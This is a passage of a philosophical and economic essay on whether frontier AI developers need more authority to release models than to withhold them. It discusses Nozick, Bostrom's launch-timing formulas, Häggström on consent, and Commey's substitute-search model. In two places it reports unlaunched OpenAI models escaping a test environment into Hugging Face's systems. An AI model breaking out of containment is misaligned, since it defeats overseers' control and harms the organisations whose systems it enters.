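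McCarthy had to refine this rule to handle two cases. In the first, a man who drives for pleasure on Sundays has a one-in-a-million chance of killing Jones, who lives beside his route. In the second, the man gets the same pleasure from playing Russian roulette on Jones with a million-chamber gun. The risk and the benefit are the same, but many people would object only to the roulette. McCarthy suggested that they care about what the man intends. A developer that expects some criminals to misuse its model, but doesn't want them to, is more like the driver.

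Under McCarthy's rule, a company could release a model without anyone's consent if it did a lot of good and the risk to each person was tiny. Most models probably meet both conditions. But the rule still treats release and withholding differently. The good from a release would probably have to be much greater than the burden, and in at least some cases anyone who imposes a risk must compensate those it harms. If a release made an attack possible, an injured patient might have a claim against the developer, but a patient whose hospital merely lacked the model would not, unless some special duty applied.

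McCarthy's rule leaves open who should judge whether the good is large enough. This matters less for driving, because drivers expose one another to roughly the same danger. Hansson builds on that kind of exchange. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk, he holds that exposing someone to a risk can be acceptable if she benefits overall from a fair system in which people share risks.

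The risk from a frontier release is more one-sided. A hospital patient can't expose Anthropic to a comparable risk, although she may gain from better medicine. Anthropic shouldn't be the only judge of whether she gains enough, because it earns money if it decides that she does. This is a good reason to require public authority, such as a regulator's approval under a law that voters can change, when a release is dangerous and individual consent is impossible. A developer that withholds a model doesn't usually need the same permission, because criminals, rather than the developer, are imposing the risk.

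### No claim to a product that nobody has offered

Defenders of this view also think that people who go without a model have lost nothing that was theirs. Frances Kamm similarly argues that someone who is allowed to die loses only life he would have had with the other person's help. Likewise, a biologist whom OpenAI denies access to GPT-Rosalind loses only discoveries she would have made with OpenAI's help. Nozick's drug researcher, who sells only on his own terms, could say the same to his patients.

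The claim holds even when the reasons for holding back are bad. If a novelist burns a manuscript in a fit of temper, her readers may think she is a fool, but they can't demand a hearing. If the founders of a start-up abandon a promising model to go sailing, would-be customers can ask for little more than their deposits back. The founders would still have the right to make that decision even if the model could have led to a cure for a disease, though it would then be a very bad decision.

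In at least five situations, however, merely withholding something does seem to wrong the person who goes without it.

### The only water hole

Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, defended strong property rights but set a limit on them. Roughly, nobody may acquire something if that leaves others worse off because they can no longer use it. The owner of the only water hole in a desert therefore can't charge whatever he likes, even if his is the only one left because the others happened to dry up. The owner of the only island in an area also can't order a shipwrecked sailor to leave.

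The developer of a frontier model is more like Nozick's drug researcher than his water-hole owner, because the model would not exist without its developer, whereas the water was there before its owner. Advanced chips are harder to get than the researcher's chemicals, but Nozick didn't count a smaller chance to acquire things as the kind of loss that mattered. A developer would come closer to breaking Nozick's rule if it bought nearly all the chips and let nobody else use them.

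Nozick also thought the case would be different if the owner's special precautions had kept the water hole from drying up. A developer could use the same defense if its model is the only good one because its researchers are better.

Many people would accept a broader duty than Nozick's. English common law long required innkeepers to take in travelers who could pay, even though an inn existed only because somebody had built it. On that principle, the duty depends on how badly people need a service and whether they can get it elsewhere. A hospital with no other adequate protection from attackers had a serious claim on Anthropic in April 2026. The claim was weaker by the end of August, when anyone could download GLM-5.3, which had nearly the same hacking skills.

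Withholding needs almost as much authority as releasing when one company is the only source of something essential. Such a company may still turn customers away, but only if they are dangerous or for a similar reason, as an innkeeper could refuse a man waving a sword.

### Rescue at little cost

Someone who can save another person from serious harm, with little sacrifice or risk to anyone, ought to do so, even if they did not cause the danger and never promised to help.

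Releasing a frontier model is rarely an easy rescue, because the developer can't give it to everyone who needs help without also giving it to people who would do harm. But the developer can often help without giving anyone the model. If Anthropic's staff found a dangerous flaw in a hospital's software while testing Mythos Preview, they could email the software's maker with almost no effort, and the fact that the hospital wasn't a customer wouldn't excuse staying silent.

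The same principle applies to filters on requests. Suppose a toddler has swallowed drain cleaner and Fable 5's chemistry filter catches the parent's question about what to do. The parent would still get an answer from a weaker model and could call a poison center, so the filter would probably do little harm. If the parent got only a refusal, Anthropic would have failed to make a very easy rescue.

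A duty of rescue therefore does little to weaken the asymmetry between withholding and releasing whole models, but it greatly weakens the asymmetry for small, specific acts of help that endanger nobody.

### Withdrawing what people rely on

Foot wrote that an actor who fails to turn up generally spoils the performance, rather than merely allowing something else to spoil it. He only stayed at home, but the theater had planned the performance around him, and by the time the audience was seated it was too late to find a replacement.

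Jeff McMahan's account of withdrawn protection is more permissive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that a person who withdraws protection merely allows harm if he provided it himself and it either needs his continued effort or isn't yet working. A man who stops his accountant from mistakenly sending a large donation merely allows harm to the villagers it would have saved, but an enemy who pulls away a firefighter's net while someone is falling does harm. A hosted model needs its developer's servers to keep running, so on this account a developer that switched it off would merely be allowing harm.

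This view seems too lenient when customers have given up their alternatives. A hospital that moved its records to a model may have canceled its old software and let go of the staff who knew how to use it. If the developer shuts off the model without warning, the hospital is worse off than if it had never used it. Even a libertarian can accept that the hospital has a claim against the developer. Roderick Long's *Abortion, Abandonment, and Positive Rights* (1993) treats the right not to be abandoned as a derivative right, which follows from other rights and doesn't presuppose a general right to help.

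The developer may stop running the model eventually, but it owes its customers enough notice to find a replacement. The Pentagon allowed 180 days for removing Claude, which suggests how long a large organization might need. If the model proves dangerous, the developer may have to act faster, just as a carmaker may recall cars that people need for work. The claim that holding back needs less authority than releasing fails for an abrupt withdrawal, but it holds again once customers have had time to replace what they lost. A canceled launch rarely raises this problem, because few businesses will have given up anything for a model they had never used.

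### Refusing some people and not others

A restaurant owner may close his business whenever he likes, but he may not stay open and turn away Black customers. They would get no dinner in either case, but he wrongs them in the second by treating them as unfit to be served while he serves other people.

Foot's doctor could give the drug to five patients rather than one because it would save more lives, but he couldn't have chosen patients because they shared his religion. A developer can wrong people in the same way when it chooses who gets access, even if it was free to give the model to nobody. Anthropic's main criterion for expanding Glasswing is how much damage an attack on a partner's code could do, which is much more like counting lives than favoring a religion.

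Nationality is a harder criterion to defend. Suppose OpenAI accepted a biologist in Boston for GPT-Rosalind and rejected one in Lahore who had the same training and worked in an equally secure laboratory. The rejected biologist could fairly ask how her location affected the risk. OpenAI might say that it couldn't easily check laboratories in Pakistan, but that would be a reasonable answer only if it had tried.

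OpenAI could remove the unfairness by withdrawing the model from everyone, though that would not help the biologist in Lahore. The exception therefore still leaves a company free to withhold a model from everyone, but gives it much less freedom to choose among customers, because it must base that choice on danger, need or some other relevant difference between them.

### Dangers the company helped to create

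A woman has poisoned the teapot a man drinks from every afternoon, and she still has time to warn him. Staying silent requires no further action, but hardly anyone would judge her silence as they would that of a stranger who happened to know about the poison. Nathan Hanna adds a choice between warning the man and saving five other people from drowning. Normally, saving five people would take priority over saving one, but it seems she must warn the man she put in danger.

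Frontier developers can be in a similar position. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI owed Hugging Face help that Google, for example, did not owe. Z.ai can't take back the weights of GLM-5.3. If it built a tool that reliably blocked attacks by that model, it could hardly justify withholding the tool from the victims by saying it had never offered it to them.

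Anthropic's responsibility for the danger from models like Mythos Preview is harder to judge. It didn't give the public those hacking skills, but it showed rivals that a model could have them, and it takes part in the competition that leads companies to build such models quickly. Someone with a small share of responsibility for a danger should have a smaller duty to help than the poisoner does, though nobody has a good way to measure that share.

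In another version of Hanna's example, the poisoner can deliver her warning only by driving over an unconscious man on a narrow mountain road. Her duty to warn doesn't extend that far, and she would have to stop even if five people were about to drink the tea. Similarly, a developer whose first model had armed attackers would owe their victims any help it could safely give, but it couldn't release a second model as the remedy if that would put a new group of people in serious danger.

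### If doing and allowing are morally the same

Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, think the difference between doing and allowing harm doesn't matter in itself. James Rachels made the best-known argument for this in 1975. In his example, Smith drowns his young cousin in a bathtub. Jones enters the bathroom planning to do the same, finds his own cousin unconscious under the water, and leaves him there. Rachels thought Jones was as bad as Smith, and concluded that killing is no worse in itself than letting die.

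Jonathan Bennett suggested that killing usually seems worse than letting someone die because it is usually easier to avoid. Most people can avoid killing with little effort, but saving everyone they could would take all their time and money. A developer with a finished model can release or withhold it with about equal effort, so this difference doesn't apply. If the same number of people would die either way, a consequentialist sees no reason to prefer withholding.

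Quinn replied that the distinction concerns how much it takes to justify an act, not how bad the act is when unjustified. The police need less reason to enter a house than an ordinary citizen does, but if they break in without good reason, that is at least as bad as a citizen doing so. Similarly, Jones can be as wicked as Smith even if letting someone die is generally easier to justify than killing. A company that kept a cure from patients out of spite might be as bad as one that poisoned them, but this wouldn't show that withholding for a decent reason needs as much justification as releasing.

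Critics can also dispute that withholding AI leaves people where they were. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between a certain and a risky treatment plan for a disease that would otherwise kill 600. The certain plan was chosen by 72 percent when it was described as saving 200 people, but by only 22 percent when the same result was described as 400 people dying. Whether people see an outcome as a loss depends on the starting point, and the starting point for AI is debatable. A hospital that can't get a new model has the same defenses as last month, but it may be less safe because attackers have improved.

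Kamm answers this kind of criticism with a case in which six people all stand to lose their lives. A driver is taking five of them to get antivenom before poisonous snakes reach their town, and can arrive in time only by running over the sixth, who is in the road. Running over the sixth person still seems wrong. The example suggests that people care about what the driver does to someone, as well as about who ends up losing what, though it doesn't show that they are right to care.

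Even if the consequentialists are right about harm, release and withholding might not need the same authority. A surgeon who is certain that an operation would save a patient still needs his consent to perform it, but not to decline it. If she declines for a bad reason and he dies, she may have broken a professional duty, but she has not taken over a decision about his body that belonged to him. Similarly, a developer that withholds a useful model can make a terrible decision that it was entitled to make.

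A consistent consequentialist will reply that authority should also go wherever it produces the best results. That may support requiring less authority to withhold than to release. If companies tend to overrate their own products, it makes sense to require permission before they endanger other people, but not before they hold back. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) argues, more polemically, that a small group should not gamble with civilization's future based on its own moral views. But if companies are too cautious, as accelerationists believe, the same consequentialist reasoning would support making them get permission to withhold.

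Critics who object to dependence on private power have a better reply, which is that if the surgeon were the only one in the country who could do the operation, people would reasonably want rules about when she could refuse. OpenAI was not in that position when it canceled GPT-6.1 Astra, so it needed little more authority than any business needs to drop a product.

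## Whether lost benefits can be recovered when a catastrophe cannot

OpenAI could presumably still release GPT-6.1 Astra if it changed its mind, whereas Z.ai can never take back the weights of GLM-5.3. Many defenders of withholding rely on this difference. They can agree with their critics that failing to help is as bad as doing harm, and still argue that waiting too long loses only time, while releasing too soon may do damage that nobody can repair.

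Economists have shown that keeping a choice open has value. But the argument for waiting also assumes that people can later recover the benefits they lose in the meantime, and whether they can varies from person to person.

### What a year of waiting is worth

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out why irreversible decisions deserve extra caution. Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* considers a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Planners who wait can still build the road next year, but they can't get the forests back once it is built. If they compare only the average results they expect today, they will build too often, because they overlook the chance to learn more and choose better later.

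Delaying an irreversible commitment can have what economists call "quasi-option value", which the OECD defines as the value of the information that people gain by waiting. This value is zero if they learn nothing during the delay.

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the information. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth 10 a year for ten years and then become obsolete. There is a 2 percent chance that it is dangerous, in which case releasing it would cause a loss of 1,000 and bring no benefits. The developer can release it now, or spend a year testing it and give up that year's benefits.

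| Choice | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 98% × 100 − 2% × 1,000 | 78 |
| Wait for a perfect test | 98% × 90 | 88.2 |
| Wait for a test that catches half the danger | 98% × 90 − 1% × 1,000 | 78.2 |
| Wait for a test that teaches nothing | 98% × 90 − 2% × 1,000 | 68.2 |

Delaying release by a year loses an average of 9.8 in benefits, whatever the developer does with the time. A perfect test avoids an expected loss of 20, so it is easily worth the wait. A test that catches half the danger avoids an expected loss of 10, so it is only just worth it, and a useless test leaves people worse off than an immediate release. If the chance of danger were below about 1 percent, even a perfect test wouldn't justify a year's delay.

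Waiting is therefore useful only for what the developer learns in the meantime, so a company that holds a model back without much of a plan for testing it will have trouble justifying the delay.

The argument also doesn't forbid irreversible decisions. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) corrected an economist who had confused the value of the information with the overall case for waiting. The information can never have negative value, but going ahead can still be the better choice overall. They quoted Arrow and Fisher's view that irreversibility lowers the benefits of an action, and that people should then weigh those benefits against its costs "in the usual way".

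### What only a release can teach

The developer in the example learns by waiting. Fisher and Hanemann contrast this with cases in which people learn only by going ahead. An oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is oil off the California coast, but a biologist can study the medicinal uses of a forest's plants while the forest is still standing. If only drilling can settle the question, the case for some drilling gets stronger. Similarly, Charlier argues in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* that the extra reason to delay releasing genetically modified organisms can disappear if releasing them is the only way to learn more.

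AI developers learn about their models both through private testing and after release. Anthropic could discover in private that Mythos Preview could attack operating systems, but it is much harder to learn that way what millions of strangers will do with a model. OpenAI had already released smaller versions of GPT-2 when it reported no strong evidence of misuse, and Anthropic refined Fable 5's biology filter while the public was using the model.

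It also matters how much of an irreversible action people have to take before they learn anything from it. An oil company can start with a few exploratory wells. Similarly, an AI developer can use selected access or a phased release to learn from a few hundred users while it can still cut them off, but it can't do this with open weights.

### Recoverable for whom?

In the example, the developer also can't recover the benefits lost to delay, because the model becomes obsolete on the same date whenever it comes out. If people instead got ten full years of benefits from the day of release, waiting for a perfect test would be worth 98, and even a useless test would do no harm beyond the delay. The argument for caution is much stronger when benefits are only delayed than when some are lost.

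In one sense every loss is permanent. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, gives the example of a man who plays tennis instead of working and never gets the afternoon back. Likewise, a country that delays an oil project by five years loses the use of that oil for those years. Sunstein thinks environmentalists who call a harm irreversible usually mean something narrower. Some mean that it removes options people may want later, as Henry's road would. Others mean that the loss is different in kind from anything that might replace it, as when a species dies out.

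Most of what people lose when a model is delayed can be recovered. A programmer who gets a better coding tool six weeks late loses six weeks of convenience, which next year's tools will probably more than make up for. But nothing makes up for a cure that arrives after the patient has died. Amodei's father died a few years before the treatment he needed became available. Humanity recovered from that delay because other patients have had the treatment since, but his own loss was permanent.

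People who call delay recoverable and catastrophe irreversible often judge delay by its effect on humanity and catastrophe by its effect on the victims. If a criminal had used Mythos Preview to shut down a hospital, some patients might have died, but the hospital would have reopened and humanity would have carried on. When a cure arrives late, the loss is also permanent for the people who die waiting and temporary for everyone else. For dangers of this size, irreversibility gives no reason to prefer release or delay, and choosing between them requires estimating how many people would die each way.

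The comparison changes if a release could kill everyone, since nobody would be left to recover. The case for withholding is strongest here, but by developers' own account, few of the models they held back in 2026 posed that kind of danger.

### Ten million years of delay

Even for extinction, the answer depends on whether people who don't exist yet count. In 2003 Nick Bostrom conservatively estimated that humanity loses more than ten trillion potential lives for each second it delays settling the surrounding galaxies, because the region could support so many people. He still put reducing existential risk (the risk of extinction, or of a disaster that permanently ruins humanity's prospects) ahead of speed. He held that cutting that risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years.

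Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay would use up only a small part of the time available. If humanity has a billion good years ahead of it, a delay of ten million years would lose 1 percent of them. An extra 1 percent chance of extinction would reduce the expected number of good years by the same amount. If humanity has several billion years ahead, the acceptable delay is longer still. Realistic delays would last years or decades, so on this view safety should come before speed almost every time.

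Nearly all the value in that calculation belongs to people who have not been born. Bostrom noted at the time that someone who cared only about existing people would have to balance safety against speed, because existing people need the technology to arrive before they die. In 2026 he examined the question from that perspective at length.

### The 97 percent rule

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when to launch AI far more capable than any human, counting only the interests of people now alive. He compares a launch to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, since about 170,000 people already die every day. He rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette because a person who declines to play that game is safe.

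His simplest model allows two choices, to launch immediately or never. Suppose a person has L₀ years left without the technology and L₁ years left with it, and that a launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once. Launching gives that person (1 − x) × L₁ years on average. It is the better choice when

(1 − x) × L₁ > L₀, which means x < 1 − L₀/L₁.

Bostrom sets L₀ at 40 years, roughly the world's life expectancy of 73 minus its median age of a little over 30. He sets L₁ at 1,400 years, the average lifespan if people always had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Since 40 divided by 1,400 is about 0.03, the rule implies that a launch would raise life expectancy as long as its chance of killing everyone is below about 97 percent, the figure in his paper.

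The result is only as reliable as the 1,400-year estimate. If a successful launch added just twenty years, L₁ would be 60 and the limit would fall to 33 percent, still far more risk than people accept from a car or a drug. If L₁ were a million years, the limit would rise to 99.996 percent, so a developer that believed its most extravagant forecasts could justify almost any gamble this way.

### How long to wait

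Nobody really has to choose between now and never, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait if safety research keeps lowering the risk. Each year of research makes the launch safer, but in his model about 2.5 percent of the people who are waiting die in that year. If p is the risk of launching today, r is the rate at which research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, the best delay is

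t = (1/r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)].

If the number in square brackets is 1 or less, waiting doesn't help. With his death rates of 1/40 and 1/1,400 and a starting risk of 50 percent, the formula gives these results:

| Yearly cut in the remaining risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

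The delays are short when research is very slow, because waiting then reduces the risk very little, and when research is very fast, because it soon removes most of the risk. In the 5 percent row, another year of research after the launch date would remove about 1.6 percentage points of risk. But 2.5 percent of people would die during that year, and about two-thirds of them would have survived an immediate launch, so waiting would no longer be worthwhile for people as a group.

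That row also shows how much the two Bostrom papers differ. Launching after 8.8 years gives people now alive an average of about 774 more years of life. Waiting sixty years would cut the risk to about 2 percent, but more than three-quarters of those people would die before the launch, and the average would drop to about 336 years. For humanity, the longer wait is far better because it raises the chance of surviving the launch from 68 to 98 percent, and a delay of a few decades hardly matters over a billion years.

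More elaborate versions of Bostrom's model mostly shift the best launch date without changing the overall pattern. The date is usually later if people care less about distant years. It is also later if they dislike gambling with their lives, since few would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them. It is earlier if life after launch would be much better as well as longer. Long waits are best only when the initial risk is very high and research reduces it at a moderate pace.

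In the most useful version of Bostrom's model, safety research goes fastest in the weeks and months after a finished system exists, because researchers can study the system itself. Progress then slows as they run out of easy problems. A pause at that stage improves safety far more than an equally long pause years earlier, and the best length is often a few months or a small number of years. In some scenarios it is even worth speeding up the earlier work to reach that stage sooner and then pausing, which Bostrom summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

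This applies the earlier lesson about waiting and learning to a much bigger decision. Bostrom also models imperfect safety tests and finds that they help because developers can launch quickly after good results and delay longer after bad ones. He adds that tests are worth much less if the people in charge won't act on a failure. His paper can therefore support a developer that builds a powerful system and holds it back to study it closely, but it usually doesn't support an accelerationist who wants to release every system the day it is finished.

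The developer should be careful with this support, because the danger in Bostrom's model begins at launch, so a finished system waiting in a laboratory can't cause the catastrophe. But in July 2026, OpenAI models that had not been launched got out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. If a finished system can do damage while people study it, there is less reason to hurry to finish it than there is in the model.

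Bostrom's results also depend on people having no other good way to live longer. He accepts that if people became confident of cutting age-related decline by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to wait fifty years for a much safer launch. But he treats this as a variation and doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. For a thirty-year-old, that probability could matter as much as the risk from AI.

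### Häggström on consent

Bostrom's paper dismayed Olle Häggström, the mathematician who wanted elections to settle how much AI risk people should bear. In *Full speed ahead!*, he observes that in some of Bostrom's cases an immediate launch comes out best even at a 95 percent risk of disaster, though only when research is making almost no progress.

Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out much of what living people want. He cares about future generations, and expects that most people would be appalled by the offer of a thousand-year life at even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030. He considers it paternalistic to reply that people are confused about their own interests, and he rejects paternalism that would probably kill everyone. He complains that Bostrom has "not a word about consent", and thinks a developer should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population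 before it builds superintelligence.

Bostrom has answered similar complaints from other readers. He said he was working out what follows from one moral view, which he doesn't necessarily endorse overall, because a complicated question is easier to examine in pieces. He also pointed out that a patient normally makes the final decision about surgery but may still want someone to work out the odds. The paper states that it doesn't advocate any particular policy.

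That is a fair defense of doing the calculation, but a weaker one of leaving out future generations. Many living people want humanity to continue, and a view that counts living people's interests might reasonably count that one. One reader suggested testing how much this matters by supposing that people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for future generations. With this modest concern for the future, in the example where a 50 percent risk falls by 5 percent a year, they would wait about 22 years instead of 9, and the risk at launch would be 16 percent instead of 32.

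Häggström's claim about the average person is a guess. Some people who turned down the offer might not believe they would get the thousand years, and some with a fatal illness might accept it. But a developer that doubts his guess has even more reason to ask people.

### Killing 97 percent to save 3

Another critic started from a footnote in which Bostrom lets the risk also stand for the share of humanity expected to die in a launch. The simple model then treats two very different launches as equal. One has a 97 percent chance of killing everyone and a 3 percent chance of giving everyone another 1,400 years. The other is certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the remaining 3 percent another 1,400 years. Both give an average of 42 more years, slightly more than the 40 people would otherwise have.

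Nearly everyone would find the mass killing monstrous. Yet someone who cared even slightly about humanity's future ought to prefer it to the gamble, because the killing would leave about 240 million people alive to have children and rebuild. The critic concluded that anyone who rejects the killing should reject the gamble too.

Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only under what conditions life expectancy rises, and that he did not mean it to show that such a risk is acceptable. His later models account for some of what it omits. He also thought there might be a moral difference between killing people by lottery and allowing technological progress to continue, even if the numbers were the same. A lottery would give some people enormously long lives and kill others, which egalitarians may dislike even if everyone had an equal chance at the start.

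The difference between killing people and letting them die could help defend a government that decides not to ban AI. It does little to defend a company that launches a system it expects to kill everyone, because that company does much more than let people die. The point about equality is not very reassuring either, because the gamble usually produces equality by killing everyone.

The critic also applied the objection to the later models, with smaller numbers. A launch at 32 percent risk has the same average as one that is certain to kill 32 percent of people for the benefit of the rest, and few would accept that either. The objection doesn't refute Bostrom's arithmetic, but it makes it hard to treat a higher average as enough to justify a launch.

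### Delays that become permanent

If a delay never ends, no one can recover the benefits lost to it. Bostrom lists this among the ways a pause could go wrong, and describes how it might happen without anyone planning it. Officials might keep postponing a launch, like a swimmer who has decided to get into cold water but keeps waiting another minute. Or the people in charge might always be fairly young and healthy, with decades to spare, and hand over to a similar group before they grew old.

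One reader suspected that the calculation itself would lead to endless delay. If it favors a three-year wait today, it might favor another three years whenever anyone repeats it, since the average person always has about forty years left. This doesn't happen in Bostrom's model, because a year of research lowers the risk and leaves only two years to wait. If research had stalled, there would usually be no reason to wait at all. The danger of endless delay comes from how people behave when the wait is due to end.

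Even a small chance that the developer will never release the model after waiting can make immediate release the better choice. In the example with invented numbers, waiting a year for a perfect test was worth 88.2 and releasing immediately was worth 78, so immediate release would be better if that chance were above about 12 percent. With the test that catches half the danger, a chance of 0.3 percent would be enough.

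The chance that a delay outlasts its purpose depends a good deal on who imposes it. Bostrom worries least about a leading company that uses some of its lead for safety work, because the pause ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium could more easily last too long, and a tightly enforced international ban could do so most easily, since development couldn't continue anywhere else. The companies' record so far is fairly reassuring. The public got both the full GPT-2 and a model in the class of Mythos Preview within months. OpenAI may never release GPT-6.1 Astra, but its customers presumably want a better model more than that one.

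If superintelligence could do even half of what Bostrom hopes, a permanent ban on it would arguably be an existential catastrophe by his 2003 definition, because the ban would drastically and permanently limit what humanity could become. Supporters of a very long pause therefore can't treat it as the safe choice unless they can also say how it would end.

### Who may accept the gamble

Even if Bostrom's numbers are right, and launching superintelligence next year would give people now alive hundreds of extra years on average, a company would still need some right to do it. In ordinary surgery, the person who takes the risk also agrees to it. A company that launched superintelligence would be imposing the risk on eight billion people without their agreement, while expecting to make a great deal of money from it.

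Bostrom points out that people who are old, sick or poor generally gain from an early AI launch, while those who are young and comfortable gain from a later one. An 85-year-old woman with a failing heart might sensibly accept a 30 percent risk that her granddaughter would sensibly refuse. Averaging their interests to choose a launch date doesn't give anyone the right to impose that date on either of them.

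The grandmother also has a complaint if the company waits. She can't have the operation on her own, so a company that puts it off for ten years has probably made the decision for her. She didn't consent to that, and an expected-value calculation can't justify giving the company's caution more weight than her own willingness to take the risk.

Waiting has one advantage that doesn't depend on the odds. If a company holds a finished system back, a legislature or an international body can still decide to launch it next year, but after a fatal launch nobody can decide anything. A company that doubts its authority therefore has a reason to leave the decision to someone with a better claim to make it, much as Henry's planners had a reason to keep the forests. The grandmother may well die before anyone decides, and she could fairly expect the company to use the time to bring the question to people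 who can answer it.

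## Whom withholding actually delays

A company that withholds a model also has to consider whom it is delaying. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview so that defenders could repair their software before attackers had a similar model. But a foreign intelligence agency that can't get a model from Anthropic may steal it, build its own or buy access through a middleman. The two technicians who run a small hospital's computers probably can't do any of that. If the agency gets such a model before the hospital does, the restriction has mostly delayed the hospital.

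### Commey's model of the search for substitutes

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this worry mathematically. In the model, a developer restricts a finished AI system that is useful for both attack and defense. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organized criminals, then look for a substitute, as do ordinary defenders spread across many organizations. Opportunistic attackers, who have little money or skill, mostly have to wait for a public release.

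Each searching group finds a substitute at a constant rate, λ, so its average wait is 1/λ years. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 13 and 17 months. A group's rate is the sum of the rates for all the routes open to it. An agency that might steal the weights, train its own model or copy a hosted one therefore has a higher rate than a hospital that can only wait for a competitor's product. Actual waits vary at random, so the slower group sometimes finds a substitute first.

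Commey then adds up how much time each group can expect to have the capability under the restriction, counting later years for less. If ρ is the discount rate, the total is

A = λ / [ρ × (λ + ρ)].

This total rises whenever λ rises. Restriction therefore gives sophisticated attackers more time with the capability than it gives defenders if and only if the attackers find substitutes faster. With ρ at 0.35, Commey's rates give attackers 2.09 discounted years and defenders 1.90, a lead of about two months. Commey calls results like this elementary, and they are mainly useful for showing which numbers an argument about delay depends on.

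A release most helps people who would otherwise still be looking for a substitute. If a group finds substitutes at a rate of λ per year, the chance that it would still have none after t years without the release is e^(−λt). Releasing a capability worth q to that group therefore adds an average of q × e^(−λt) to what it can do at that point. When the capability is equally useful to both groups, the one slower to find a substitute gains more.

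Withholding a model may delay attackers more than defenders. In Commey's counterexample, attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 a year and defenders at 1.5. After one year, the attackers would have an 82 percent chance of still lacking a substitute, compared with 22 percent for the defenders, so a release would add about 3.7 times as much to the attackers' capability as to the defenders'. This could happen if several companies sold similar models only to vetted customers, who would include banks but not ransomware gangs.

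Attackers who search faster than defenders can still gain more from a release if the model is much more useful to them. If attackers search at a rate of 2 and defenders at 0.5, and the capability is five times as useful for attack, attackers gain 0.68 from a release after a year and defenders gain 0.61. A teenager who could never have stolen a frontier model gets nearly its full value on the day it comes out. Showing that foreign spies will soon have a capability anyway is therefore not enough to show that everyone should have it.

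### Four release policies and 2,048 sets of assumptions

Commey scores four policies by their benefits over time, minus the harm and a one-time loss for irreversible damage. That loss is usually larger for open weights. Nobody knows the true inputs, so Commey chose ranges for thirteen of them, spread 2,048 combinations across those ranges, and recorded which policy scored best in each.

| Policy | What the developer does | Share of combinations in which it scored best |
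|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | Hosts the model and decides who may use it | 18.3% |
| Defenders first | Gives chosen defenders the model, then publishes the weights with safeguards | 31.3% |
| Safeguarded open weights | Publishes the weights at once, with safeguards that skilled users can remove | 43.6% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | Publishes the weights at once, with few safeguards | 6.8% |

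These shares are not probabilities. A coat might be the best choice at 60 percent of the temperatures from −30 to 40 degrees, but that is not the chance of needing one tomorrow, and the percentage would change if the range started at −10. Commey's shares also depend on the ranges used. Controlled access scored best in 7.7 percent of combinations when Commey narrowed the ranges and in 32.3 percent when Commey widened them, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4 percent.

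Opportunistic misuse affected the results much more than sophisticated attackers' rate did. Controlled access won 2.5 percent of the time when there was little opportunistic misuse and 38.2 percent when there was a lot. As sophisticated attackers' rate relative to defenders' rose from the slowest quarter of its range to the fastest, controlled access fell from 25.3 to 12.9 percent of wins. The argument for open release on the ground that China will get there anyway therefore concerns one of the less influential inputs, at least in this model.

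The model also assumes that attackers and defenders find their substitutes independently. In 2026, one of the main routes to a substitute opened to both at once. When the Chinese company Z.ai published GLM-5.3, everyone could download it on the same day, but some could use it sooner than others. For the earlier Kimi K3, a very large open model, the Chinese company Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialized chips, which a small hospital won't have. Commey tests this situation separately and finds that immediate release with safeguards beats a defenders-first window only when defenders put the released AI to use sooner than sophisticated attackers do. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports one critic's view that they don't, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware crew can.

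### How long Mythos Preview stayed ahead

Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long sophisticated attackers need to find a substitute. An intelligence agency that had copied Mythos Preview would be unlikely to announce it. But the dates on which other developers caught up set an upper limit on this time, because an attacker has to wait at most until anyone can download a good enough model.

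Other hosted models were the first to follow Mythos Preview. On April 7, 2026, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) cited a source who said OpenAI was finishing a similar model for a small set of companies. AISI says Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April, brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it has observed. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 widely that spring, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that skeptics considered it on par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks.

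The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes two studies in which even small open models reproduced most of the vulnerability analyses that Anthropic had showcased. But these models were at best a partial substitute for Mythos Preview, which could both find flaws and break into networks. Commey points out that a model can replace another for the first task without replacing it for the second.

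Open models that could do both took longer. In a UK–US study in July, Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent for cyberattack ability, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). GLM-5.3 followed in August and nearly equaled Mythos Preview on one test of writing exploits. On a broader index, however, it matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier, before Mythos Preview (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

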